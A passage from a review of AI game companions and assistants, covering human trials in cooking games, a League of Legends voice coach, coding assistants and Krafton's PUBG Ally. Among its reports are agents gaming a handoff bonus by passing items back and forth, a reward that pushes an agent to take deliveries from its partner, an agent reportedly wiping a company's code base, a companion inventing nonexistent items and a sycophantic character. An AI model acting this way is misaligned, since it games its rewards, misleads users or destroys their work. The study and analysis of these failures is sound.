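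A simpler bonus for every handoff lowered scores in Pipeline, a kitchen where cooks have to pass ingredients along a chain. Teams of three averaged 48 points with the handoff bonus, 105 with no bonus and 156 with the follow-up bonus. Some teams with the handoff bonus just passed items back and forth.

Ahmad and colleagues split the agent into two parts. One picks from a handful of "skills", or patterns of behavior, and the other carries out the chosen skill. During training, the agent earns a bonus when a skill leads to situations that are similar across partners but different from those other skills produce. Each skill is meant to suit a recognizable way that a partner might play, such as circling the kitchen clockwise.

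### Scores with people

| Trial | People | AI partners compared | Play per person | Score of the new partner | Opinions of the new partner |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Zhang and colleagues | 73 | 6 | 6 games of 200 timesteps in one kitchen | Significantly higher than all rivals | More adaptable, less frustrating, less in the way |
| Kang and colleagues | 40 | 7 | 35 one-minute games in five kitchens | Highest in all five kitchens | Highest rating for teamwork |
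| Sheng and Paleja, one person with AI | 10 | 3 | 9 games of 400 timesteps in three kitchens | Significantly higher in one kitchen | Generally favorable |
| Sheng and Paleja, two people with AI | 20 | 3 | 9 games of 400 timesteps in three kitchens | Significantly higher in one kitchen | Generally favorable, but less trusted than the human teammate |
| Ahmad and colleagues | 19 | 2 | Two 20-minute sessions | Higher average in all five kitchens | None reported |

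Zhang and colleagues' result is impressive because their agent had never trained in either of the two kitchens, while four of the five agents it was compared with had trained in the same kitchen where people played with them.

Sheng and Paleja found clear gains in only some kitchens. In Pipeline, people playing one-on-one with the AI scored 251 with the new partner, against 217 with maximum entropy training and 174 with GAMMA, the method that generates partners from a learned model. The p-value for the comparison with GAMMA was 0.0039, the lowest possible for a two-sided test of this kind with ten people after correcting for two comparisons, so apparently all ten scored higher with the new partner than with GAMMA. Teams of two people and an AI improved significantly in Forced Coordination, where they scored 479 against 435 and 423. This version of the game also gives points for intermediate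 steps, such as putting an onion in a pot, so its scores are not comparable with those from the standard game.

The gains in Ahmad and colleagues' study are harder to interpret. They report an improvement of 22% to 47%, but the averages in their table work out to 30% to 75%. The largest percentage gain, in Forced Coordination, is a rise from 20 points to 35, which is less than one extra soup at 20 points each. Some kitchens may also have had fewer than 19 players, because an average such as 118.18 is possible with 11 games but not with 19.

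In all four studies, the researchers' own method won. The results may still be right, but designers know how to get the best out of their own method. Kang and colleagues, for example, tuned two settings of theirs separately for each kitchen. Maximum entropy training did worse than the new method in three of the studies, and Fictitious Co-Play did worse in two, so it is fairly safe to say that people score higher with newer partners than with those from around 2021. Nobody has tested the four new methods against one another with people, so we don't know which is best.

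### Do people prefer the partner they score with?

In *Evaluation of Human-AI Teams for Learned and Rule-Based Agents in Hanabi* (2021), Siu, Peña and colleagues had people play the card game Hanabi with two AI partners, one that followed hand-written rules and one trained by reinforcement learning. The two teams scored about the same, but people preferred the rule-based partner, which the scores alone would not have shown.

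In the 2026 cooking trials, by contrast, scores and opinions agreed. Participants scored highest with the partner from Zhang and colleagues, rated it best at adapting to them, and found it less frustrating and less obstructive than its rivals. Kang and colleagues asked participants how much they agreed with the statement "The AI partner and I coordinated well as a team", and the partner with the highest scores got the best rating. Strouse and colleagues had found the same pattern in 2021 with Fictitious Co-Play.

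However, these trials could not have reproduced the Hanabi result, because none of them included a rule-based partner. They compared learned partners only with each other, and the scores differed. The omission matters because hand-written rules can still score well in these kitchens. In simulations of the three-cook version of Pipeline, Sheng and Paleja found that a simple hand-designed routine for passing items outscored every learned team.

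The ratings may also partly reflect the game's score, because people gave them soon after playing, when a good score could easily improve their view of the partner. Researchers could check this by comparing ratings from games that ended with the same score. The score can also affect measures of behavior. Kang and colleagues counted collisions per delivery, and their partner had the fewest. But if two teams each collide ten times, and one delivers two soups while the other delivers five, the first has five collisions per delivery and the second has two. The second team then seems to coordinate more smoothly only because it delivered more soups.

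Sheng and Paleja found that people who played in pairs with the AI trusted their human teammate more than any of the AI partners, including the one that raised their scores. Nine of the ten pairs took part in person, and the researchers did not control gestures or glances, so the human teammate had ways of building trust that the AI lacked. A fairer comparison would hide who controls each cook.

A score can also miss a partner's manner, as with the efficient but cold one in *CollabBench*.

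### Who does which job

A team's score can also stay the same while one partner does more of the work. McDonald and Gonzalez had 23 people play 20 games of Cramped Room with the same self-play agent. Over time, the humans delivered a growing share of the soups, but the team delivered no more than before. In a parallel study, 18 pairs of humans improved steadily.

McDonald and Gonzalez suggest that the agent could do most of the work alone, which hid whatever the humans were learning. This can't be the whole explanation, because two copies of the agent delivered about 7.5 soups per game, well above the human-AI teams, so those teams could still have improved. People may also have learned to do the part of the job they liked while the agent's behavior stayed the same.

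Participants earned a bonus of three cents per delivered dish, which may have encouraged them to deliver, and some may have thought that only their own deliveries counted. McDonald and Gonzalez present the study as a demonstration of their software, and it covers one agent in one kitchen. Still, it shows why researchers should record what each player did as well as the team's total.

Some training methods push the agent towards the job that these players took over. In four of their five kitchens, Ahmad and colleagues subtract 20 points from the agent's reward whenever its partner delivers a soup. This cancels the 20 points that the team earns, so the agent is rewarded only for its own deliveries. They intended such adjustments to make the agent take on complementary work, but this one also gives it a reason to get to the serving area first. Laidlaw and colleagues warned of a similar problem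 in Minecraft, where an assistant might gain by taking blocks away from the player. People scored more with Ahmad and colleagues' agent, but there was no questionnaire, so there is no way to tell whether they minded how it behaved.

None of the four cooking studies included a direct question about whether a partner had overruled the player. The closest questions were whether the agent got in the way and whether players often had to change their own actions to suit a teammate. A player could answer no to both and still feel that the agent had made all the decisions.

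### A companion that gives advice

In a complicated game, beginners may need advice more than an extra teammate. *LeagueBot* (Lee, Cho and Yoo, 2026) describes a voice companion for *League of Legends*, a competitive game in which two teams of five try to destroy each other's base. Players have to know something about 171 characters and the items that suit each one. The companion used OpenAI's GPT-4.1, which newer models have since overtaken, and received live information about the match, such as the score and the player's gold. Players asked questions aloud, and it answered in a synthetic voice.

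An early version also spoke unprompted after a period of silence. Some of the six people who tried it found that it interrupted them during fights. One said, "I wish it wouldn't talk when I'm concentrating." The researchers switched this feature off. Participants also disliked the coaching style, which was meant to let them decide for themselves. When a player asked which of two items to buy, the answer "Both are fine" didn't help them choose.

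In the main study, 33 novices in Seoul each played one match with LeagueBot and one without, in random order. They could look things up online in both matches. The table shows their average ratings, where p is the probability of a difference at least this large if the companion had no effect.

| Measure | Without LeagueBot | With LeagueBot | p |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mental challenge | 5.26 | 4.58 | 0.002 |
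| Challenge of acting quickly and accurately | 6.08 | 5.50 | 0.003 |
| Challenge of making decisions | 4.50 | 4.44 | 0.86 |
| Tension | 4.08 | 3.61 | 0.04 |
| Enjoyment | 5.13 | 5.21 | 0.72 |

Players found the game easier with LeagueBot but did not enjoy it significantly more. They won 47% of matches with LeagueBot and 56% without it, a difference that could easily be chance. The lower tension is also uncertain, because Lee and colleagues tested five measures without correcting for the number of tests. Under a standard correction, only the first two results in the table remain significant.

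Interviews help explain why the game felt easier. About half of the participants valued being able to ask basic questions without embarrassment. One worried about bothering friends with such questions, and another expected that LeagueBot would "not scold me for not knowing". Players also felt understood when an answer fitted the current match, for example when they asked where to place an item that reveals part of the map. One player had learned from statistics websites what was popular, but not why.

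The complaints were mostly about speed and accuracy. Some answers took more than five seconds, so one participant stopped asking during fights. Others had to listen to a long explanation before they heard the recommendation. LeagueBot also suggested items that do not exist, a serious fault in a companion for beginners, who are the least able to notice. Problems with the style or quality of its answers were mentioned by 42% of participants, and technical problems by 39%.

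The study compared LeagueBot only with having no companion, so it cannot separate the value of the advice from the value of having company. The researchers also turned off the game's text chat, where abuse is common, so they did not test how well LeagueBot comforts beginners when other players insult them.

Switching off unprompted speech stopped the interruptions, but it also means that LeagueBot cannot warn players about dangers they have not noticed. Such warnings are among the most useful things a companion could offer. A companion that recognized the rare moments that call for a remark, like those in the recordings of Pan and colleagues, might have fared better than one that spoke after a fixed silence.

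### What makes an agent seem human

*Hierarchical Control in Multi-Agent Games* (Hösch, Sestini and colleagues, 2026) compared three types of agent, scripted, learned and language-model, in a study with 15 people. The study was closer to the Hanabi comparison than the cooking trials were, but the participants played against the agents, not alongside them. Two teams of two fought for control of a zone in games of at most a minute. The scripted agents followed a hand-written set of priorities, and the learned agents used a single policy for everything. In the third type, a language model chose one of four learned skills for each agent about twice a second: move to the zone, fight, defend the zone or retreat.

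Nine participants found the language-model team the most human-like, five chose the learned team and one chose the scripted team. Hösch and colleagues report p = 0.027 for this split, although a standard chi-square test gives about 0.04. Both results depend mostly on how few people chose the scripted agents. The difference between nine votes and five could easily be chance, so the study does not show that people find the language-model agents more human-like than the purely learned ones.

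The scripted agents got the lowest average ratings on every question, including enjoyment, which is the opposite of the preference in Hanabi. One plausible reason is that players need to anticipate what a partner will do, but get bored with a predictable opponent. This is only a guess, because the games, agents and players all differed.

One participant said the agents felt more human when "they adapted their behavior to mine". But the language model received only a description of the current situation, such as health, distances and visible enemies, and no record of how the person had been playing. Some of the apparent adaptation was probably just variety in the agents' behavior. A player's feeling of being understood is therefore weak evidence that an agent has inferred anything about the player. Even the language-model team averaged 2.8 out of 5 for human-likeness, below the neutral score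 of 3.

### How far the findings reach

People score higher with agents whose training included varied partners than with plain self-play agents or older population methods. Among learned partners, the one that scores best usually gets the best ratings too. Several groups have found each of these results with different participants, though nearly always in the same few kitchen layouts.

Each of the other findings comes from one small sample. Only 20 people compared their trust in human and AI teammates, 23 took over deliveries from a single agent, and 33 novices found *League of Legends* less demanding with a voice companion. The complaint about interruptions comes mainly from a pilot with six people, though one would expect it in a fast game.

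The cooking trials also tested only coordination on a known goal. LeagueBot likewise served players who were all trying to win, and it answered their spoken questions. Human evidence on inferring a hidden goal comes mostly from the 16 Minecraft builders and the 12 volunteers who tested MindZero, though the researchers chose the goal in the Minecraft trial. An ordinary player might want to try a silly strategy, help a friend or stop to admire the scenery, and a partner trained to maximize soup output would treat all of these as mistakes.

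Most participants were paid strangers who spent little time with each partner. The time was five minutes in total in the trial by Kang and colleagues, and a single match of about 26 minutes with LeagueBot. Players can find a new partner exciting at first and tiresome after a week, or annoying until they learn its habits.

There is almost no evidence on whether players become more skilled. LeagueBot made the game feel easier while it was there, which could mean players were learning or were relying on it. To find out, researchers would need to let novices use such a companion for several weeks, take it away, and compare their play with that of novices who had practiced for the same time without one.

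## Tests outside games: what carries over to real assistance

The trials so far took place inside games, but three things from them might be useful elsewhere: a training method, a trained model, and a finding about how people respond to help.

Luo and colleagues separate reuse from transfer. Reuse means using something made for one task, such as a recording or a piece of code, as an input to another. Transfer means that a system stays competent when the game, controls, players or task change. Reuse does not establish transfer, so researchers who claim transfer have to name what changed and test whether the system still has the skill.

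A training method carries over if researchers apply it from scratch in a new setting and it beats the methods already in use there. The learning algorithm DreamerV3, for example, works with the same configuration on more than 150 tasks, but it learns a separate policy for each. A trained model carries over if the same network does better in the new setting than a comparable one that wasn't trained on the game, and the researchers state how much they retrained it. A finding about people carries over if someone repeats the comparison with different people doing different work and gets the same result, even if the software is different.

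### Empowerment for programmers

*Training LLM Agents to Empower Humans* (Ellis, Myers and colleagues, 2025) applied empowerment, which researchers had mostly studied in simple game-like worlds, to code completion. A completion assistant suggests code as the programmer types, but it often guesses too far ahead. The programmer then accepts a long block and has to fix the part that rests on a wrong assumption. Ellis and colleagues wanted an assistant that writes the obvious part and stops where the programmer has a real choice to make.

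Their method prepares the training examples as follows:

1. Take a finished program and cut it at a random point.
2. Have a language model estimate the probability *p* of the text that follows the cut, for every possible length.
3. Keep the longest stretch for which −log<sub>2</sub> *p* is below a threshold η.
4. Train the assistant to write exactly that stretch and then stop.

With η = 0.32, the stretch must have a probability of at least 80%.

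The method relates to empowerment because a programmer's next piece of text cannot carry more information about the finished program than the text itself contains. Predictable text contains little information, so the programmer gives up little influence over the program by leaving it to the assistant. But text that is hard to predict doesn't always give the programmer much influence. A variable's name, for example, can be hard to predict and make no difference to the program. The method therefore measures empowerment only indirectly, through predictability.

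The assistant was trained on 4,138 programming-contest problems, each with a language model's attempted solution. In simulation, the same language model played the programmer on 554 other problems. The share solved with one version of the assistant was more than double the share solved with its best rival.

Ellis and colleagues then recruited 18 people. Each worked on one of two Python problems, for 25 minutes alone and then for 15 minutes with each of two assistants, in a random order hidden from both participants and researchers. One was the empowerment assistant, and the other was an untrained model that could suggest at most 20 tokens (short pieces of text) at a time. 78% of participants would rather use the empowerment assistant (p = 0.015, apparently from a one-sided test). They accepted 8.1% of its suggestions and 6.2% of the other assistant's.

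The acceptance rates don't reflect how many suggestions each assistant made. The empowerment assistant made about 208 per person and the rival 333, so people accepted roughly 17 and 21 respectively. The empowerment assistant's suggestions were also about half as long. Participants evidently liked an assistant that wrote less for them, but the main measures don't show whether they solved the problem any faster. The version they used was much less cautious than the one in simulation. It used η = 4, which admits stretches with a probability as low as 6%, because people in a pilot had tended to prefer that setting.

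### A chat assistant trained as an assistance game

Laidlaw and colleagues end their Minecraft paper by proposing a similar setup for language models, but they did not test it. The actions would be messages in a conversation. The hidden goal would be a written description of a task, and a language model would play the person with that task. Another language model, which can read the description, would judge at the end whether the assistant had completed the task. In a version for programmers, the goal would be a set of tests that the code must pass. Some tests would be hidden from the simulated programmer, to give the assistant a reason to look for bugs that the programmer has missed.

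They expect such an assistant to ask questions when it is unsure of the task. They also expect it to have less reason to deceive, since fooling the simulated person would not fool a judge who knows the task. The second benefit depends on the judge being hard to fool.

Suh and colleagues have since built nearly the same thing, although they do not present it as a test of the proposal. They used reinforcement learning to train a small language model as an assistant, in conversations of up to five exchanges with simulated users. Each user had an intent taken from a real conversation, such as rewriting a text concisely. The two models that scored the conversation were given this intent, but the assistant was not.

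The conditions differed only in the simulated user. In one, the researchers instructed a language model to play a user. In another, they first fine-tuned that model on messages from real users. They then had 283 people write a blog post, a creative piece or a personal statement. At each of at least five turns, participants compared replies from two assistants side by side and chose the better one.

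| Assistant | Score with role-played user (0–100) | Score with fine-tuned user (0–100) | Checklist items satisfied on real requests | How often people preferred it to the untrained assistant |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Untrained | 68.5 | 60.9 | 51.1% | – |
| Trained with role-played user | 88.5 | 72.9 | 53.6% | 51% |
| Trained with fine-tuned user | 88.7 | 82.5 | 61.5% | 58% |

The assistant trained with a role-played user improved on every automatic measure, yet people preferred it no more often than chance. Role-played users are probably too easy to help. In an example from *Flipping the Dialogue* (2025), GPT-4o poses as a user and writes such simple, direct messages that the assistant easily solves a coding task. Suh and colleagues found that a larger fine-tuned user model produced a better assistant, but a larger role-playing model did not.

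*Training User Simulators with Latent Intrinsic Feedback* (2026) describes a simulated user that assesses each reply in the first person. After training, every assistant in its comparison improved on the checklist benchmark that Suh and colleagues used. This result should be treated with caution, because the role-play assistant in Suh and colleagues' table also improved on that benchmark.

The assistance-game setup has therefore carried over to chat, with a modest benefit for real people, but the AssistanceZero algorithm has not. Suh and colleagues used ordinary reinforcement learning without goal prediction or tree search. This approach failed in Minecraft, but it probably works in chat because a language model can already write a decent reply and the user's first message reveals much of the goal. None of the evaluations measured deception, so this part of Laidlaw and colleagues' argument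 remains untested in chat. Nobody seems to have published a trial of the version for programmers either.

### A kitchen with hidden preferences

*Rational Clarification by Assistive Agents via Value-of-Information Reasoning* applies assistance games to ADAPT, a text-based household simulator with over 230 objects. The assistant has to prepare a meal, such as an omelet, for a user whose preferences it cannot see. The user might want non-dairy milk or drinks served first.

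The assistant, REVOIR, has a language model propose possible preferences and score how well each fits the conversation. Before asking a question, it simulates how users with those preferences would answer and estimates how much the answer would improve the meal. It asks only if the expected improvement outweighs the burden of asking.

REVOIR satisfied 56.0% of new users' preferences, compared with about 44% for a model that other researchers fine-tuned to ask questions, while asking about a fifth as many questions. It also beat an assistant that always asked by about six percentage points. However, the users were simulated and left all the cooking to the assistant, which asked its questions before it started, so the task is more like taking an order than helping someone who is already cooking.

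A physical robot would face further problems, such as dropping a plate. The cooking trials all took place on a screen, where that never happens, so their results can't show whether the same methods would work for a robot that shares a real counter with someone.

### Help that nobody asked for

Programmers react to too much help from an assistant much as some of LeagueBot's early testers reacted to its interruptions. *Need Help?* (Chen, Zhu and colleagues, 2024) compared an ordinary chat assistant with versions that also made unprompted suggestions. Programmers completed 12% to 18% more tasks with those versions. When suggestions came more often, programmers still got more done, but their preference for that assistant over the ordinary one fell by half.

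In *Developer Interaction Patterns with Proactive AI*, Kuo, Sergeyuk and colleagues (2026) studied the same question at work. They added unprompted advice on code quality to a commercial code editor, and 15 professional developers used it on their own projects for five days. The developers opened 52% of the 155 offers that came just after they had committed code (saved a finished piece of work to the project's history). One developer said the offers that came after rejecting an AI edit felt "like advertisement", and the developers opened 31% of these 39 offers and dismissed 62%.

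Kuo and colleagues attribute the difference to timing, but the offers also differed in content. After a commit, the AI offered to review finished work, whereas after a rejected edit it offered more help to a developer it had just disappointed. Developers may also have opened offers without using the advice.

Still, people have now complained about unwelcome interruptions in a game, in a controlled programming study and at work. This is the best example so far of a finding about people that carries over from games to real assistance.

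### Agents trained in games

Google DeepMind's SIMA 2, introduced in 2025, is a trained model that might carry over to assistance outside games. Luo and colleagues list it among systems that use one set of weights across many games. However, it follows instructions, so the person has already stated the goal. Its success in an unfamiliar game may also come from skills that many games share, such as navigating and using objects.

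Luo and colleagues describe an experiment that trained game agents in 120 configurations. Skill with the controls carried over widely, but knowledge of a particular world helped only there and in related worlds. In another test, agents could bring one product of their experience from one Minecraft world into another, but it didn't reliably help them. If experience transfers this poorly within Minecraft, an agent's skill at games is weak evidence that it could help with someone's housework.

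Capobianco, van Seijen and colleagues (2026), in *Coachable Agents for Interactive Gameplay*, trained agents at Sony to do a task in whatever style a person requests. The reward has a fixed part for the task and an adjustable part for the style:

*R* = *R*<sub>task</sub> + Σ<sub>i</sub> θ<sub>i</sub> *R*<sub>i</sub>

Each *R*<sub>i</sub> rewards one style, and θ<sub>i</sub> sets how much that style counts. The agent receives these weights as input, so a person can change them during play. In the action game *Horizon Forbidden West*, the agent switched to a newly requested weapon in about 0.7 seconds on average. In the racing game *Gran Turismo*, it could go up to 60% longer between pit stops, though this added two to three seconds per lap.

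Capobianco and colleagues also trained a simulated humanoid to walk with one of three arm poses and a requested step length. It matched the requests about 95% of the time. An agent trained without style inputs never matched the arm pose and matched the step length in about 5% of cases.

This is good evidence that the training method works beyond games. However, no trained model was reused across settings, because each had its own agent and its own variant of the algorithm. The humanoid's only task is to walk, so it doesn't help anyone. The weights θ resemble the hidden goal in an assistance game, but here the person sets them openly. A companion could perhaps infer them from how a player fights and then use such an agent to match the player's style, but Capobianco and colleagues did not try this.

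### Where real tasks differ from games

Game assistants can rely on a list of possible goals, such as the pairs of objects in MindZero's grid game or the collection of houses used for AssistanceZero. A person at home may want something that nobody has listed. REVOIR deals with this by having a language model write candidate preferences in ordinary words. Examples still help, since giving REVOIR other users' preferences raised its score with new users from 49.5% to 56.0%.

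The Minecraft assistant also sees every block. The assistant in Kuo and colleagues' study could fetch files from across the project, but files often don't record why someone wrote the code as they did. One developer pointed out that some repetition was unavoidable given what the code had to do. Only 27% of participants rated the assistant's suggestions as reliable.

A misplaced block takes one action to remove, so a game assistant has less reason to ask before acting than an assistant whose mistakes are harder to undo. Suppose a cook is equally likely to want oat milk or cow's milk. The right milk is worth 1, the wrong milk 0, and asking subtracts 0.1. If the assistant can't undo its choice, guessing is worth 0.5 on average and asking 0.9, so it should ask. If the cook can correct a wrong guess for a loss of 0.1, guessing is worth 0.95 on average, so the assistant should guess. REVOIR behaved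 this way in a question-answering test, asking fewer questions when simulated users could correct it. Outside games, mistakes are sometimes permanent or expensive. REVOIR's developers cite a 2025 news report that an AI agent from the coding company Replit had wiped a company's code base during a test run.

A personal statement has no agreed score like the one Overcooked gives for a soup. Suh and colleagues found that training with the fine-tuned simulated user, rather than the role-played one, made the largest difference in creative writing, where it raised the share of checklist items satisfied by 12.9 percentage points. In mathematics and coding, where answers are usually right or wrong, the difference was not significant. A test with an agreed score could therefore miss much of the harm from an unrealistic simulated user. Even in a game, a score can fail to capture what someone means.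 Capobianco and colleagues rewarded their agent for removing parts from enemy machines, whether it detached or destroyed them, and it learned to blast them off with explosives.

Most sessions outside games are also short. The programmers in Ellis and colleagues' study spent 15 minutes with each assistant. Kuo and colleagues observed developers for five days. The share of offers that developers opened stayed stable, which the researchers interpret as a sign of lasting usefulness. But the number of computers in active use fell from 18 to 8. If the people who disliked the assistant stopped first, the share would stay stable even as the assistant lost most of its users.

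People also may not know what they want. Someone writing a personal statement may discover what they want to say only after reading a bad draft. Suh and colleagues' simulated users kept one intent throughout a conversation, just as the Minecraft player's blueprint never changed. The study's human participants chose a topic from a list and answered questions about details such as the audience before they began, which made the study orderly but settled much of the goal before the assistant could help.

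### Do games isolate the hard part?

One can defend games as deliberate simplifications. On this view, the hard part of assistance is working out what another person wants and fitting one's actions to theirs, and a game lets researchers study that without also dealing with these complications.

One finding from games also held in chat. Suh and colleagues found that training with imitations of real people helped, as Carroll and colleagues had found in cooking games seven years earlier. The cooking result gave reason to expect that role-played users would be poor training partners.

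Games have been a worse guide to which method will work. Two approaches that failed in Minecraft have done reasonably well elsewhere. Ordinary reinforcement learning improved the chat assistant. The second approach is to act only when the person's next move is predictable. The Minecraft assistant that did this built hardly anything, but Ellis and colleagues used a similar principle for their coding assistant, and most participants preferred it. The Minecraft result measures work done and the coding result measures preference, but code also contains many more routine passages that an assistant can safely complete.

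*Rational Clarification by Assistive Agents via Value-of-Information Reasoning* argues that existing solvers for assistance games, including AssistanceZero, cannot handle goals and conversations in ordinary language. In a game, the designers supply the possible goals and the score. In chat or household work, producing these is a large part of the problem, so a method's rank in a game is weak evidence of its rank there.

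## Deployed companions in commercial games: how they work and what their makers report

A companion in a commercial game has to work during live matches, for players who are not taking part in a study. The best-documented example is PUBG Ally, an AI teammate for the shooting game *PUBG: Battlegrounds*. Players land on an island, search buildings for weapons and fight inside a shrinking safe zone until one player or team is left. Krafton, the game's South Korean publisher, calls Ally a "co-playable character" to distinguish it from scripted non-player characters. KRAFTON (2025) announced plans to let players try it in early 2026, and the public beta opened on 17 June.

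### From a spoken request to an action

Ally runs on software from the chipmaker NVIDIA. In an interview that NVIDIA published during the beta, Krafton's research lead Hyunseung Kim and project manager Yujeong Son explained how the system works. Suppose a player asks Ally to find a Beryl, a type of rifle:

1. A speech recognition model turns the player's voice into text.
2. A language model with 2 billion parameters reads the request and calls tools that look up the state of the match. The tools cover Ally's own condition, the player, nearby items and any fighting.
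3. Each tool returns a short description in plain text, such as which weapon Ally holds and how many bullets are left.
4. The language model produces a spoken reply, an action for the game, or both.
5. A speech model reads the reply aloud, while a behavior tree carries out the action.

A behavior tree is a hierarchy of conditions and actions that a game runs through many times a second. Ally's tree handles moving, aiming and immediate reactions in a fight, while the language model handles requests, coordination and conversation. Events in the game can also trigger the model, so Ally sometimes speaks or acts without being asked.

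Krafton tried larger models in the cloud, but Kim and Son found that replies often came too late for a live match. The small model runs on the player's graphics card, which avoids sending data over the internet, but it has to share the card with a demanding game. Krafton stores the model's numbers at lower precision so that the game and Ally both fit on a card with 8 gigabytes of memory. It also keeps most of the model's instructions the same between turns, so the model can reuse earlier computation and process only what has changed.

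To make the task manageable for such a small model, Krafton restricted Ally to one map, Sanhok, and a fixed list of items. The list separates items that Ally can use, items that it can recognize but not use, and items that don't exist in this mode. Krafton gave this reference material to a much larger model, which produced example responses for the small model to learn to imitate. For the Korean version, Krafton used A.X K1, a 519-billion-parameter model it had helped develop, according to Inven Global's *'AI PUBG Teammate' Raised Through Tens of Thousands of Matches*.

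The game engine handles much of what Ally does. Its tools return text, so the language model never has to recognize an enemy or a rifle on the screen. In *크래프톤 "AI 봇 너무 잘하면 이용자가 싫어해…사람 같은 캐릭터 목표"*, the Korean journalist 곽 (2026) reports on a talk by Seong Jun-sik, who heads Krafton's game AI research, and says the company's next step is a system that understands images and speech together.

### When words and actions conflict

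Krafton's chief AI officer, Lee Kang-wook, told Inven Global that the hardest technical problem was controlling speech and action at the same time without the two conflicting. They can conflict because the work is split between the language model and the behavior tree, which run at different speeds and use different information.

In an invented example, a player tells Ally, "Stay with me while I heal." The language model checks the match, finds no enemies nearby and answers, "I'm right here." Producing and speaking the answer takes two seconds, but after half a second someone opens fire and the behavior tree sends Ally running to a rock, so the player hears "I'm right here" from a teammate who has just left. If the tree updates 30 times a second, it runs 45 times between the first shot and the end of the answer.

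Krafton trained the language model to recheck the match before making a claim. This prevents some false statements, but it can't help when the situation changes after the check. Because the tree has priority over the language model, Ally sometimes doesn't do what it said it would. If the tree had to wait for the language model, Ally's speech and actions would agree more often, but Ally would react too slowly to survive. A designer could also have Ally cut its sentence short or announce the change of plan, though an announcement adds more talk when the player most needs to listen.

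Kim and Son told NVIDIA that deciding which tasks belong to which part took a lot of engineering work. Their automated tests check that Ally's speech matches its actions.

### What Ally stores between matches

Ally keeps a profile of each player with their name, preferred weapons, favorite landing spots and any personal details they have mentioned, along with a record of earlier matches. Kim and Son describe a tester who asked Ally to look out for a Beryl rifle in one match. From the next match on, Ally looked for it without being asked again. Another tester mentioned their name once and heard Ally use it in the following match.

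This is the closest that Ally comes to acting on an unstated goal, but the player did state the preference once, so Ally has to infer whether it still holds. The tester might have wanted a Beryl because they were already carrying the right ammunition, and then the rifle would be useless in a match where they had none. Krafton learned of these successes from players' comments, which show what people noticed and liked. Measuring how often Ally guesses right would require counting the remembered items that players accepted and the ones they left on the ground.

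Lee said that Ally doesn't learn by itself during play. The stored profile changes the language model's input, but the model stays the same until Krafton releases a new version.

### Forty thousand matches in internet cafés

Krafton collected data by renting whole internet cafés and recruiting more than 1,000 PUBG players, who played about 40,000 matches with development versions of Ally, according to Lee. Luo and colleagues report nearly 39,000 sessions, probably from the same data collection.

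That is far more human data than academic researchers usually have. AssistanceZero's player model, for example, is based on 18 games. Krafton's data also show how people talk to the companion and when they cooperate with it. Recordings of two humans playing together would not include what people do only with an AI, such as testing whether it obeys a silly order.

Krafton kept replacing Ally with improved versions while it collected the recordings. This kept the recordings relevant, because players respond differently to a better teammate. But it also means the 40,000 matches were played with many versions of Ally, so they are not a representative sample of play with the version later released to the public.

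The testers had volunteered to play with an AI teammate. They averaged up to 40 matches each, enough to learn how it behaves, but a player at home may give up after one bad match.

### Krafton's score for a good teammate

Krafton needed a way to choose between versions. Its first attempt was a weighted sum of measurements of Ally's speech and actions:

score = *w*<sub>1</sub>*m*<sub>1</sub> + *w*<sub>2</sub>*m*<sub>2</sub> + … + *w*<sub>n</sub>*m*<sub>n</sub>

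Each *m* is a measurement, and each *w* is that measurement's weight. The testers' own ranking of the versions differed considerably from the ranking that the score predicted.

In an invented example, version A carries out 90% of orders and makes 60% of its remarks at a good moment, while version B carries out 80% of orders and makes 85% of its remarks at a good moment. If orders have a weight of 0.8 and timing 0.2, A scores higher, 0.84 to 0.81. If testers care equally about both, B scores higher, 0.83 to 0.75. The measurements are the same, so the ranking depends on what the developers assume players value.

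Krafton responded by giving testers several versions at each update and adjusting the weights to fit their preferences. This is sensible, but a score with many weights can be made to match almost any ranking of a few versions. The revised score is trustworthy only if it also predicts how testers rank versions that were not used to set the weights. Krafton can easily check this, since every update brings new versions. Even if the score passes, one set of weights describes an average tester, and a beginner may welcome constant advice that an experienced player would find unbearable.

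Seong rejected winning more matches as the target for Ally, though it would have been simpler. According to 곽, he said that players dislike bots that play too well. Krafton wants a partner that people would choose to play with, and is developing Ally at levels that range from just filling an empty place to matching a human's skill. Maximizing the team's score, as most of the cooking agents do, would be the wrong objective for this purpose.

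### The public beta and its reception

The beta ran from 17 June to 1 July 2026 in a mode called Ally Duo, where each player teamed up with an Ally. According to tbreak's *PUBG's New AI Teammate Is Live*, it closed at 7 a.m. UTC on 1 July. That was still 30 June in parts of the Americas, which is probably why NVIDIA gave 30 June as the last day. Players needed an NVIDIA RTX graphics card, and Krafton made them agree to a separate notice first. They could speak English, Korean or Chinese.

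Early reactions online were mostly unfavorable. TechRadar's *Forget NPCs, now we have CPCs* (2026) describes some players as curious but a larger group as mystified or scathing. Several complained that the character, Ella, talked too much, which can hurt players in this game because they need to hear footsteps and gunshots to locate enemies. The article's writer found Ella "painfully artificial" and close to sycophantic, but thought she might suit people who have no friends online or want to avoid abuse from strangers. He was judging from NVIDIA's demonstration video, and many of the commenters may not have played with Ally either.

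Krafton's survey results were more favorable. Luo and colleagues, who cite the PUBG Ally Team's own 2026 paper on the system, report a 25.1-point margin in favor of recommending Ally. This figure covers only surveyed players whose matches appear in the game's records, so it excludes people who never played.

The margin between yes and no answers doesn't show how many players answered no. If everyone had answered either yes or no, about 63% would have recommended Ally and 37% would not. If half had been undecided, about 38% would have recommended it and 12% would not.

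The survey and the online comments may both be accurate, because they come from different people. Players who disliked the idea had little reason to enter the mode, and those who quit after one match were unlikely to fill in a questionnaire. The survey is stronger evidence about people who chose to play with Ally, and the comments show that many others didn't want to.

On an earnings call on 29 July, Krafton's chief executive, Kim Chang-han, said the response to Ally's fun and quality was encouraging. *크래프톤 "펍지 엘라이, 긍정적 반응 얻어…업그레이드 버전 개발 중"* (문, 2026) reports that he said the company was developing an upgraded version and considering whether the feature could make money. The AI and Games Conference's *From NPCs to Teammates* (2026) lists a talk by Hyunseung Kim on 10 November about lessons from real players and live deployment.

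So far, Krafton has said that it scores Ally by what testers value in a teammate. A paid service would give Krafton a reason to include spending or return visits in that score, which would make the score partly an engagement objective. The chief executive's statement doesn't show that Krafton has done this.

### F.A.C.U.L. and uncertain commands

Players usually control AI squadmates with a command wheel, which can express "attack" but not "clear the second floor". *F.A.C.U.L.* (Wei, Yang and colleagues, 2025) describes a companion that Tencent, the Chinese games company, built to understand such orders by voice in the shooting game *Arena Breakout: Infinite*.

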